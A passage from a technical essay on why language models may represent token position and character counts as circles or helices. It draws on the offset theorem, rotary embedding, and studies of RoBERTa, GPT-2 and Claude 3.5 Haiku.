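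An offset score isn't enough to prove the strong form, because the list includes parabolas and spirals. It would be enough if the distance between any two keys depended only on their offset. *Analytic theories around the simplest screw* (2023) traces the study of such curves, called screw lines, to Kolmogorov, von Neumann and Schoenberg. According to *An Introduction to Harmonic Manifolds and the Lichnerowicz Conjecture* (2010), the distances determine a screw line up to its placement in space. Shifting every point to the next one must then be a rigid motion, which can only rotate the curve and move it steadily in one direction. In finitely many dimensions, this leaves lines, circles and helices, possibly with several circles at different speeds. A parabola doesn't meet the condition, since the points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are 1.4 apart while $(10, 100)$ and $(11, 121)$ are 21 apart.

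The strong form would therefore be true if attention compared tokens by their distance in a shared space. But a head has separate query and key matrices. If the keys grow in some directions and the queries shrink by the same factor in those directions, the scores stay the same.

### What a limit on length rules out

That compensation can't go on forever if the vectors have limited length. Layer normalisation usually limits their length, and Lian notes that the bound holds however long the text is. If $A$ has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in size, the keys grow without limit, and if it has one smaller than 1, the queries do, because they move by the inverse of the transposed matrix. A repeated eigenvalue of size 1 adds a polynomial factor, which also grows. The eigenvalues must therefore be distinct and of size 1, so $A$ is a rotation (or at most a reflection) in suitable coordinates.

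If a head computes an exact offset score for unlimited positions from queries and keys of limited length, its keys move around circles at one or more speeds, with two trivial exceptions. An eigenvalue of 1 adds a constant, and an eigenvalue of −1 makes a coordinate alternate between odd and even positions.

Under this limit, a line gradually works less well as the text gets longer. Suppose the scores from a linear encoding must stay between −10 and 10. Over 10 positions, each token can score 2.2 higher than the one before it, and the latest token gets 89% of the attention. Over 1,000 positions, the difference is only 0.02, and the latest token gets 2%. With a circle that takes 12 tokens to complete and scores in the same range, the right offset scores 1.3 higher than its neighbours in a text of any length. The pattern repeats every 12 tokens, but Han and colleagues showed that adding circles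 that turn at other speeds can fix this.

Layer normalisation causes more trouble for a line than this calculation implies, because it rescales the whole vector, not only the part that stores position. For example, a token might have content of length 10 and store its position $t$ as a perpendicular component of length $t$. Moving from position 10 to 11 then turns the rescaled vector by 2.7 degrees, but moving from 1,000 to 1,001 turns it by less than a thousandth of a degree. At position 1,000, the content is only 1% of the vector's length, so other heads would have trouble reading it.

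Zhang measured the effect of multiplying the sinusoids by unconstrained polynomial terms of higher degree. At 32,768 tokens, an index of the length of the query and key vectors reached about 6 trillion, and attention collapsed. When Zhang replaced distance with a compressed version of it, the index was 2, but the scores distinguished distant positions less well.

Because circles produce bounded scores, they can't keep attention concentrated as a text grows. Lian shows that if scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no token in a text of $t$ tokens can get an attention weight above $e^{2B}/t$. With scores between −2 and 2, this limits each token to 1% of the attention at about 5,500 tokens. With scores between −10 and 10, the bound has no effect until the text reaches hundreds of millions of tokens, so in practice it matters mainly for heads with small scores.

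Scores can also force circles, even in short texts, when a head looks for tokens with the same value as the current token and uses the same map for queries and keys. The table of scores is then positive semidefinite, meaning that it could be a table of dot products among a single set of vectors. Andersson and Carlsson explain that, under this condition, a Toeplitz table whose rank is smaller than its number of rows must be a sum of sinusoids with positive weights, where a constant counts as a sinusoid of zero speed. This is the Carathéodory-Fejér theorem, which holds without exception for finite tables. A head that looks two tokens back does not meet the condition, because its largest score is not at offset zero.

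### Rotary embedding and ALiBi as solutions

Designers of position encodings have reached much the same list from a different starting point. They multiply each query and key by a matrix that depends on its position, and they want the score to depend on the offset between the two positions, whatever the tokens contain.

In a blog post, the trading firm Jane Street tries to list every scheme of this kind. It assumes that position acts linearly on queries and keys, that position affects the score only through offsets, and that the effect changes continuously. Shifting by $s$ and then by $t$ must be the same as shifting by $s + t$, so the combined matrices satisfy $A(s+t) = A(s)A(t)$. All continuous solutions have the form $e^{tX}$ for some fixed matrix $X$. If $X$ can be diagonalised, the possibilities are exponential growth (which the firm rejects as impractical), decay, no positional effect,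 and rotation with or without decay. Pure rotation is rotary embedding, and the models RetNet and Mamba-3 use rotation with decay.

If $X$ can't be diagonalised, polynomial terms appear. The post's author at first doubted that these had any practical use. Then a reader brought up ALiBi, whose linear penalty seemed to fall outside the classification. In fact it comes from the simplest matrix of this type,

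$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

after adding two coordinates to the queries and keys. The post uses a frictionless hockey puck to explain this matrix: the puck's velocity stays constant and its position grows linearly with time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same unification in *Group Representational Position Encoding*. In their framework, rotary embedding preserves the length of every vector and ALiBi does not. For ALiBi, the matrix applied to the keys must be the inverse transpose of the matrix applied to the queries, as in the offset theorem. A rotation is its own inverse transpose, so the same matrix can be applied to both queries and keys.

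Other derivations reach rotations more directly by making stronger assumptions. *Encoding word order in complex embeddings* (2019) requires that a fixed linear map shift any position by a given offset and that the codes stay bounded. Qin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Linearized Relative Positional Encoding*, assume instead that queries and keys are multiplied by the same matrix $M_t$ at position $t$, and that position has no effect on the score at offset zero. Then $M_t^\top M_t = I$ for real matrices, so every $M_t$ preserves lengths and angles, which rules out decay and linear penalties. van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025), in *A Circular Argument*, add that for a one-dimensional sequence, any such family of rotations is equivalent to rotary embedding with suitable speeds, because the query and key matrices can absorb the change of coordinates.

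Designers can derive the rotation by assuming that queries and keys are treated alike, but that assumption isn't justified in the functional-use explanation, because a trained head learns its query and key matrices separately. For stored features, the argument for circles therefore has to rest on the limit on length. ALiBi avoids that limit by adding its penalty after the dot product, where normalisation can't affect it, so its success isn't evidence that a model could store position along a long line.

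The two schemes also work well together. Zhang trained language models with about 200,000 parameters on texts of 1,024 bytes and tested them on texts of 32,768 bytes. On all three text collections, rotary embedding with adjusted speeds plus a linear penalty gave the lowest loss. If a model stored position in its vectors and used it to compute this kind of combined score, the keys would form a helix, or a curve with several circular parts and a linear drift.

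However, finding a circle in the residual stream does not show that a head uses it to measure the offset between two tokens. *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention* (2021) proves that with one sine-cosine pair, the score depends only on the offset if and only if the query-key matrix is a rotation multiplied by a constant. If a head reads only the cosine coordinate, its score for tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is $\cos(\omega i)\cos(\omega j)$, which depends on both positions and not just on the offset.

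### Ways round the theorem

The rank limit doesn't restrict a head that has at least as many dimensions as the feature has values. Each value can then have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the query-key matrix can produce any table of scores. This doesn't help with token positions, because a text may have far more of them than a head has dimensions. But there are only seven days of the week and twelve months, so the offset theorem puts almost no constraint on how a model represents them. If a model arranges the days in a circle, it must be for some other reason.

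*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) uses perpendicular codes of this kind. The codes repeat with some period, and the score is 1 when the offset differs from a chosen number by a multiple of that period, and 0 otherwise. They satisfy the theorem because one matrix moves each code to the next, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle. In principle, they are a sum of circles at every available speed. But a plot of them would show only points that are all the same distance from each other, so calling codes "a sum of circles" is informative only when there are far fewer circles than values.

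The theorem also assumes unlimited positions. Andersson and Carlsson's counterexample for finite tables, translated to our setting, has 1 in two opposite corners and 0 everywhere else. This table has rank 2 and its scores depend only on the offset, but no exponential polynomial with two terms fits them. The proof still works for a finite text if removing the last position from the table leaves the rank unchanged. In the corner example, removing it lowers the rank from 2 to 0.

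Language models also hide later tokens from each query, so half of the table has no effect, but this makes little difference to $f$. The mask allows every pair of a query after a given position and a key before it, so Kronecker's theorem still applies to those pairs. $f$ may differ from an exponential polynomial at the first few offsets but must equal one from then on.

Softmax provides a little more freedom, because it cancels terms that depend only on the query, as it did with the parabola's $t^2$. The attention weights depend only on offsets whenever

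$$s_{ij} = f(i-j) + c_i$$

for any numbers $c_i$. Subtracting $c_i$ from each row changes the rank of the table by at most one, so $f$ is still an exponential polynomial. The keys now follow the slightly looser rule $k_{j+1} = A k_j + v$, with a fixed vector $v$. This makes some schemes cheaper without adding new kinds of function. ALiBi's penalty $-m(i-j)$ equals $-mi + mj$, and softmax ignores the first part. As Lian observes, what remains is a bonus that depends only on the key's position. Penalising distance and ranking later tokens higher are therefore the same operation when the model can't see later tokens, and one coordinate is enough for it.

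Allowing approximate scores is a much bigger loophole. A head that looks for the previous token must score that token clearly above the others, but the others' scores can vary. Suppose every position has a random code of 64 coordinates, and each token's vector contains its own code and a copy of the code for the position before it. The query reads the copy and the key reads the token's own code. As with the names, the right token can get almost all of the attention, even though no line, circle or fixed matrix connects one code with the next. However, looking back two tokens or more takes another 64 coordinates of the residual stream for each offset, while one set of circles works for all offsets.

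Experiments with images also suggest that models can do without exact offset scores. Van de Geijn and colleagues built Spherical RoPE, a version of rotary embedding whose scores do not depend only on the offset between two image patches. It learned at least as well as the exact versions. A version that kept exact offsets but used a single rotation speed did worse than the other rotary schemes. So having several speeds may matter more than exactness, at least for images, where position has two dimensions and exactness imposes further restrictions.

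The theorem also constrains only the coordinates that a head reads, as the months with perpendicular vectors illustrated, and only at the layer where the head reads them. An earlier MLP layer could convert a position stored as, say, a separate code for each digit into the sine and cosine just before a head reads them. A probe in the first layers would then find no circle, although attention uses one later.

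### What remains of "must"

If a head computes an exact offset score over far more values than it has dimensions, and the lengths of its queries and keys stay within a fixed limit as the range grows, its keys must trace circles, apart from the trivial exceptions. The sines and cosines must then be linearly decodable from the residual stream at that layer. Lines and parabolas remain possible over a limited range, but the difference in score between neighbouring values shrinks as the range grows. If approximate scores are good enough, no particular shape is required. The remaining argument for circles is then the weak form of the functional-use explanation, that they handle many offsets with few coordinates.

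The theorem also suggests a better test than looking for a familiar shape in a plot. Researchers can take a head that seems to use offsets, fit a single matrix that maps each key to the next, and check whether the matrix predicts keys at positions left out of the fit. If it does, the matrix's eigenvalues show whether the head uses a line, circles or a helix. If no single matrix works, the head relies on approximation or a lookup, and the theorem doesn't explain how its keys are arranged.

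## Do trained models encode position as the argument predicts?

Token position is the best case for the functional-use explanation. A text can have thousands of positions, far more than a head has dimensions, and many heads attend at a fixed offset, so the conditions of the offset theorem nearly hold. The evidence that best fits the explanation comes from RoBERTa and GPT-2, both released in 2019. Both models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's starting vector. These position vectors start out random, so any pattern in them comes from training. Most current language models don't learn position vectors like these, and the evidence for lines or circles in their residual streams is much weaker.

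### Waves in RoBERTa

RoBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words, and its tokens can attend both forwards and backwards. In *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023) treated each of the 768 coordinates of its position vectors as a series of 512 values and split it into waves of different frequencies. The position vectors had strong peaks at certain frequencies, while the word vectors of a sample text had none. Four dimensions accounted for 51% of the variance in the position vectors, and twelve accounted for 92%.

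To find out whether attention uses these waves, they split the query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, ordered by how much each pair contributes to the score. In heads that attend by relative position, the coordinates of the queries and keys along several of these directions formed waves when plotted against position. The waves came in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so the queries and keys moved around circles as position increased.

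The waves in the keys were also shifted relative to those in the queries. In one first-layer head, two of the waves matched best after a shift of two or three tokens to the left. The head's waves reinforced each other just to the left of the current token, where the head attends, and cancelled out further away.

To shift waves of different frequencies by the same number of tokens, the head has to turn each by a different angle. A shift of one token turns a wave that repeats every 10 tokens by 36 degrees and a wave that repeats every 20 tokens by 18 degrees. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found that the angles in the trained matrices were roughly proportional to frequency, as the offset theorem leads us to expect of a head that uses several frequencies.

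In another experiment, they reset the position vectors to random values, froze every other part of RoBERTa, and retrained it on text with three meaningless tokens after each real one. The heads then attended to every fourth token, where the real words were. When given "This is an" followed by a blank, padded in the same way, the retrained model suggested "exercise" and "essay", while the original had suggested "and" and "the". Position vectors can therefore adapt to fixed query-key matrices. The experiment doesn't show why waves emerge when vectors and matrices learn together, and the output layer may also have influenced the vectors.

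The waves can't explain every head. The fastest wave repeats about every eight tokens, which is too slow to separate one token sharply from its neighbours, yet one head in the eighth layer attends almost entirely to the token immediately to the left. This sharp peak in attention disappeared when Yamamoto and Matsuzaki set all the word vectors to zero and kept the position vectors, but it stayed when they shuffled the words instead. So the head seems to depend on the words differing from one another, but not on which words they are. It may use the copying scheme from the discussion of random codes, in which earlier heads copy part of each word to its neighbour and the later head matches the copy with the original.

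### The helix in GPT-2

Yamamoto and Matsuzaki got different results when they applied the same analysis to GPT-2, which predicts the next token and lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones. Its position vectors contained only slow waves, most of which took more than 51 tokens to repeat. In the head they examined most closely, the angle of the turn didn't grow with frequency, so the waves didn't share an offset. They concluded that their account of RoBERTa can't be applied to GPT-2.

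Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia established that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, according to Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. Yedidia found that three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance of the 1,024 position vectors in the smallest GPT-2. Yedidia also plotted nine models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford had trained separately, and the helix was clear in all but the largest OpenAI model. In the OpenAI models, the first hundred or so positions stray from the curve. Ning and colleagues still saw the helix in the middle layers of GPT-2 Large after averaging over 128 passages from books.

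A helix is one of the shapes on the theorem's list, but packing many values into a few dimensions could also produce one. So we still need to know whether attention heads read the helix and what they use it for.

### Blurring the position vectors

Yedidia tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, which are common in GPT-2 small. In 69 of its 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than a token at any other offset. The most extreme, a head in the fifth layer, gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined.

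The test divided GPT-2's positions into groups of 5, 10 or 20 neighbours and replaced the position vectors in each group with their average, so all the tokens in a group had the same position vector. A head that found the previous token by matching these vectors could no longer distinguish it from the others in its group. But GPT-2's output hardly changed, and the three main previous-token heads kept almost the same attention patterns. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

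The helix could still matter to these heads despite this result, because the early layers create new position information. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token an average over a different stretch of text. To measure position in the later residual stream, Yedidia fed the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean vector, which left only what varied with position. At the third layer, these vectors also formed a helix. It followed a different curve from the original but lay in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace, with angles of 8 to 10 degrees between the two subspaces.

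Yedidia then blurred these updated vectors in groups of ten. Blurring them just before a previous-token head in the third layer badly damaged that head's attention pattern, but blurring them just before the extreme head in the fifth layer had little effect. The early heads therefore do depend on a helix, but on the one that the first layers have rebuilt.

They don't use it to match an offset, though. In the third-layer head, scores near the current token rise with position, so position alone would give the current token the highest score. But the head also lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, most of all the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. GPT-2 has learned an approximate version of the trick in *The Transformer Cookbook*, where a head ranks tokens by position and tokens cannot attend to themselves. GPT-2's version fails when a word appears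 twice in a row, because the head then lowers the previous token's score as well. Yedidia also observed this failure.

The query points along the helix at the current position instead of towards the target. On a circle, that direction is a quarter turn from the current position's own vector, so one fixed matrix can produce the right query from every position. A straight line would also rank later tokens higher, but less sharply. If scores must stay within fixed limits, a circle that completes a turn every 500 tokens separates the scores of neighbouring tokens by about six times as much as a line covering all 1,024 positions. However, tokens three-quarters of a turn back score higher still on the circle, so the head needs other waves, or the helix's steady drift, to keep those scores down. The quarter turn may also explain what Yamamoto and Matsuzaki saw in GPT-2, since a head whose query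 points along the curve turns every wave by the same angle, whatever its frequency.

The fifth-layer head instead combines the outputs of earlier previous-token heads. When Yedidia stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers, the fifth-layer head's attention pattern broke down, even though the position vectors were intact.

GPT-2's helix is thus a shape that the explanation predicts, and some of the model's heads depend on it. But those heads use it to rank positions, which requires only scores that rise towards the current token, and many other curves would produce such scores. The helix supports at most the weak form of the explanation, because it can rank positions more sharply than a line can.

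### Circles inside the head

Rotary encoding changes the problem, because it rotates the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ after the head has computed them from the residual stream. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R(j-i)\,k_j$$

where $R(j-i)$ rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend only on the distance between the tokens. If the head computes the same query and the same key from every token, the score is a sum of waves in that distance:

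$$s_{ij} = \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

The rotation speeds $\theta_l$ are fixed, and the head's weights set the sizes $A_l$ and the shifts $\varphi_l$. To attend at a fixed offset, the head needs only something that all tokens have in common, and no information about position from the residual stream. The offset theorem still holds, since the rotated keys trace circles, but these circles exist only inside the head.

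Trained models do encode position as the argument predicts. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that give an average of at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed offset, between zero and four tokens back. In these heads, either the queries or the keys were nearly identical across tokens before the rotation, with a single direction accounting for more than 90% of their total squared length on average. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this is possible because all the word vectors point partly in a common direction. In Qwen, the similarity comes from large constants that the model adds to queries and keys. The heads kept most of their preference for the offset even on sequences of random tokens, so most of that preference can't depend on the meaning of the text.

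Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, saw the same solution develop in one-head models trained from scratch to copy the token one, two or three places back in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. For the two longer offsets, a shared direction accounted for 80% to 86% of the squared length of the queries and keys, compared with under 2% if there were no shared direction. When the task was to copy the previous token, the shared direction alone favoured the current token, and the head used the tokens' content to lower the current token's score. This is close to GPT-2's method, even though a rotation can in principle pick out the previous token directly.

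On sequences of 48 tokens, the rotary model still copied the previous token with 83% accuracy. A model with learned position vectors fell to about 7%, close to chance, because training had never updated its vectors for positions beyond 16. This experiment can't show which curve the vectors in a longer learned table would follow, because a head with 64 dimensions can give each of 16 positions its own direction.

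Rotary encoding also leaves position out of what a head copies. *RoVE* (2026) notes that the value matrix treats a token the same way wherever it is relative to the query. DeepSeek-V4 is an exception. It uses the same compressed vector for keys and values, so position gets into the copied information and the model has to undo the rotation afterwards.

If the needs of attention's query-key scores shape the position vectors a model stores, then rotary encoding, which applies position directly to the queries and keys, should change those vectors. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) compared small six-layer models that fill in hidden words and have no causal mask from which to infer position. A linear probe explained between 82% and 99% of the variance in token position in the first five layers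 with learned position vectors, but never more than 32% with rotary encoding. A linear probe can miss position stored as a circle that repeats every few tokens, but nothing in the rotary model would produce one.

Lequeu and colleagues also built a model that combined two ways of encoding position. It had learned position vectors, stored in 48 coordinates of their own, and a separate adjustment to the score for each range of distances. Two dimensions then held 94% of the variance in the position vectors, compared with 23% in the ordinary model with learned vectors. The fast waves almost disappeared, leaving a slow curve. Most heads still relied on this curve, but the model used it to track sentences and paragraphs.

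I think this is the best evidence on position for the functional-use explanation, because the stored shape changed when something else took over measuring distance. But the model also kept its position coordinates away from the output layer and gave them much less room, which could also explain the change.

### Position from the causal mask

Models that predict the next token have another source of position information, even without positional encodings. Irie (2025) explains in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* that such a model can distinguish different orders of the same tokens if it has more than one layer. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the stored position to similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens.

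A simple case shows how this similarity can arise and what shape it gives. Suppose a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, and the words in the text have unrelated vectors of equal length. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of the first $i$ word vectors. For $j \le i$, the cosine similarity of the outputs at positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sqrt{j/i}$$

The averages at neighbouring positions are therefore similar, but their similarity depends on the ratio of the positions, not the offset. It is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10, and 0.9995 for positions 999 and 1,000. The averages point in different directions in each text, so a probe would find no fixed line or circle, although a head could still compare two tokens within a text. Real words are related to each other, and later layers can reshape the result, but an even average alone does not produce the arrangement that exact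 offset scores require.

Position information from this source also depends on the tokens being different. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the input to a model without position encoding is one repeated token, every head attends evenly and the output is the same at every position. It also shows that attention to particular positions develops slowly in such models early in training. But a model that has been trained with rotary encoding can then work without it. After 14,000 training steps with the encoding and 2,000 without, a model matched one that kept it for all 16,000 steps, and did better than one that never had it.

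Rotary models also have a causal mask, and the traces of position in them are strongest at the start of a text, where averages change fastest. In LLaMA-7B, Ning and colleagues found that the vectors for early positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud with no visible order. They could not tell whether rotary encoding caused this pattern or whether the vectors converge as each token draws on more of the text.

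Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much a token's absolute position helps predict attention beyond what the distance between tokens already predicts. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, absolute position explained a further 25% to 31% of the variance for the first five tokens, and less than 2% for tokens beyond the first 25. Part of the effect comes directly from softmax, which divides attention among more tokens as the text goes on. After removing the mask, they found that between 9% and 35% of the effect remained, which they attribute to position stored in the residual stream. In a Llama model, replacing the vector of the marker that opens every text removed 40% of this remaining part for the first five tokens.

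Ruscio and colleagues also removed the direction in the residual stream that best predicted position. The effect fell by only 3%, whereas switching off 52 heads at random reduced it by 17%. This is evidence against heads relying on a straight-line encoding of position. They could still rely on a circular one, which would partly survive the loss of one direction, but Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the stored information is spread over many directions.

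### Position in a list

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a move towards models that use rotary encoding in only part of the network, including Gemma 4, Command R7B and Llama 4. In one common design, layers that attend only to nearby tokens use rotary encoding, and layers that can attend to the whole text have no position encoding. Any offset that these long-range layers use must come from the residual stream or the mask, so attention again requires stored position.

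Enouen and Galhotra tested whether models use a related feature, an item's place in a list. They gave models 20 pairs, such as objects and the boxes that hold them, and asked for the partner of one item. They then replaced part of the residual stream with vectors from a second text, chosen so that the answer would show whether the model was retrieving by place in the list or by content. Retrieval by place was the most common method in all 13 models that apply rotary encoding in the same way throughout, while a content-based method was the most common in all nine hybrids. Rotary models therefore store a kind of position in the residual stream and use it for retrieval. Rotary encoding measures distance in tokens, which doesn't directly give an item's place in a list.

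A controlled comparison of models with 665 million parameters showed that removing rotary encoding made them rely less on place in the list. Shortening the attention span in half the layers did not have this effect, but also removing rotary encoding from the long-range layers cut the ratio of place-based to content-based answers from 0.30 to 0.14. Linear probes suggested that the models then stored position less accurately. Without rotary encoding, the long-range layers needed stored position more, but training did not produce a better encoding of it, and the models relied more on content instead.

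## Does the argument hold for counts and other ordered quantities?

Rotary encoding gives a model the relative positions of tokens, but tokens vary in length, so it doesn't give the number of characters in a line. The model must compute that number from the tokens and store it in the residual stream. Character counts therefore test the functional-use explanation better than token position does in a rotary model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. They found heads that compare two stored counts at an offset, much as the offset theorem describes. But they also showed that a curve similar to that of the stored counts can arise without attention.

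### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. It must estimate the limit from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit. In the study's main example, the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline instead.

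For most experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

They defined the count at a token as the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. When they averaged Haiku's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve, and it took six directions to capture 95% of their variance. In the first three directions, the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe still recovered the count from an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the count is encoded along a straight line.

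Two experiments showed that Haiku uses these six dimensions. Erasing them at an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the six-dimensional average for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line. But this edit moves a token from one point on the curve to another, so it would work equally well if the counts lay on some other shape.

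A better hint that the curvature is useful is that Haiku builds the count with more heads than a straight line would need. Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single head could produce a straight-line count for short lines. It would attend to the last newline by default, give each later token a fixed share of attention, and write a vector in proportion to that token's length. Haiku instead combines several heads in its first layer. Each attends to the newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones, and the heads switch at different distances. Each head's output moves roughly along one ray, but the sum of the outputs bends. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

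### Heads that match two counts

Each newline token also carries a count, the width of the line it ends. Some attention heads in Haiku, called boundary heads in the study, compare this width with the count at the current token.

The head's query matrix maps the curve of counts into its query-key space, and its key matrix maps the curve of widths into the same space. The matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. With an offset of five characters, for example, count 45 would line up with width 50, and count 95 with width 100. The query-key score then peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width of the text. At that point the head attends to the newline token and writes a signal that the line is nearly full.

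To check this, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for every count and every width and compared the probes' weight vectors. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices acted on them, each count was most similar to a slightly larger width, and the similarity was almost 1. A random head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

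Probe weights only approximate the model's own vectors, but the heads' actual attention matched the prediction. Each boundary head attended to the newline most strongly at its own characteristic distance from the end of the line.

A single boundary head can't measure the space left, because its attention falls on both sides of its peak. The first head the study examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. Another head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve, and two directions hold 92% of the variance in the number of characters remaining. Erasing this two-dimensional subspace again mainly harmed newline prediction, and changing the remaining-character count encoded in it changed whether Haiku broke the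 line.

Attention errors also cause counting errors. Some heads involved in counting attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku stopped favouring the line break. Across 180 inserted character pairs, the pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to reduce the newline's probability more.

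### Comparison and resolution

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for storing a count in several dimensions, one of which is that it helps an attention head compare the count with a width. If count and width each lay along a single direction, a query-key score could only multiply the two values. That would rank the widths, but it couldn't pick out the width that differs from the count by a chosen amount. With more dimensions, the values of each quantity can lie on a curve, and the head can rotate one curve onto the other so that the score is highest at the chosen difference.

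The other reason is that Haiku has to distinguish neighbouring counts despite noise. The probes' typical error of about five characters suggests that the noise is considerable. If neighbouring counts must be one unit apart, a straight line for 150 counts is about 150 units long, and even if it is centred on zero, the vectors at its ends have a length of 75. With the same spacing, all the vectors on a single circle have a length of 24. Combining three circles of equal size, which turn once, twice and three times over the 150 counts, reduces the length to 11. The three circles occupy six dimensions, the same number as Haiku's curve.

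Query-key scores can't compare counts that are represented along a line. They could compare counts along a parabola if its vectors didn't grow too long. Even with a limit on vector length, a circle that goes around once over the whole range of counts would be enough for comparison. The additional turns make nearby counts easier to tell apart.

### The same curve without attention

A simulation in the study shows that resolution alone can produce a rippled curve like Haiku's, without queries, keys or text. It confines 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions and arranges them in a ring. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball, a shape other researchers have observed for colours, dates and years in language models.

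The ripples come from fitting a sharp pattern of similarity into too few dimensions. Suppose each value should resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to everything else. With values evenly spaced around a ring, Gurnee and colleagues show that the best approximation in a few dimensions consists of sines and cosines. In five dimensions, a sharp enough peak gives a similarity close to

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

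where $\theta$ is the angle between two values on the ring. The similarity is 1 for a value with itself and falls to zero at 72 degrees. It then drops to about −0.25 before rising again to 0.2 on the opposite side. Haiku's counts show the same rebound, with moderately distant counts having negative similarity and more distant ones positive similarity again.

Crowding therefore explains the ripples without appealing to attention. But boundary heads also need a linear map that shifts every point along the curve. If one head matches each count to the equal width and another matches it to a width five characters larger, and both read the whole curve, combining their matrices gives a linear map that moves every width five characters along. Gurnee and colleagues note that curves like those in the simulation generally don't allow such a map, but that Haiku's curve does. Sines and cosines fitted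 to Haiku's curve capture at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible directions do. This is close to what the offset theorem predicts for a head with limited vector lengths.

Similarities that depend only on the difference between two values are not strong evidence for attention's role, because the sine-and-cosine solution also has them and comes from crowding alone. The simulation loses this symmetry because its points settle into one of many uneven arrangements.

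The same symmetry can come from the statistics of language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that this pattern leads word-embedding models, which learn from such co-occurrences and have no attention, to place the months on circles. Historical years, which don't wrap around, form a rippled open curve. This explanation fits words better than character counts, because a count of 87 is not a word that appears near other words in the text.

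Haiku also represents token length on a curve, though no known offset comparison requires it. Averaging the starting vectors of all tokens of the same length, for each length from 1 to 14 characters, gives points on a loop with an extra ripple. The counting heads tend to attend more to longer tokens, which involves ranking lengths, and they use the lengths they copy to correct the count. Neither operation requires matching one token length to another at an offset.

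Other details of the count also fit the resolution explanation. The curve becomes more sharply rippled over the first few layers, as the model refines its estimate. The number of characters remaining has a smaller range and needs only two dimensions. Haiku's features for the count respond to wider ranges as the count grows, so their spacing isn't uniform, whereas exact offset scores from steady circles would require uniform spacing.

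The boundary heads are good evidence that attention can use a curved feature at an offset and that a straight line would not work for these heads, but they are much weaker evidence that this use caused the curve. To test this, one could train one model on text with a fixed line width and another on text with varying widths. The first model could break lines by checking whether the count has passed a fixed threshold, without matching it to a width. If its representation of the count were as rippled as the second model's, and could be shifted along its own curve just as well, attention's comparison could not be the main cause.

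### Counting in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same curve in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at each layer. The best $R^2$ was 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.79 for Llama3.1-8B. GPT-2 reached only 0.36, even though its position vectors form a helix.

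In most of the models, the average vectors for different counts formed a smooth curve that looked like a helix in its first three directions. Those directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, where they accounted for 79%. The curve seems simpler than Haiku's, which needs six directions to account for 95%. It was also clearest later in the network, between the third and eighteenth layers.

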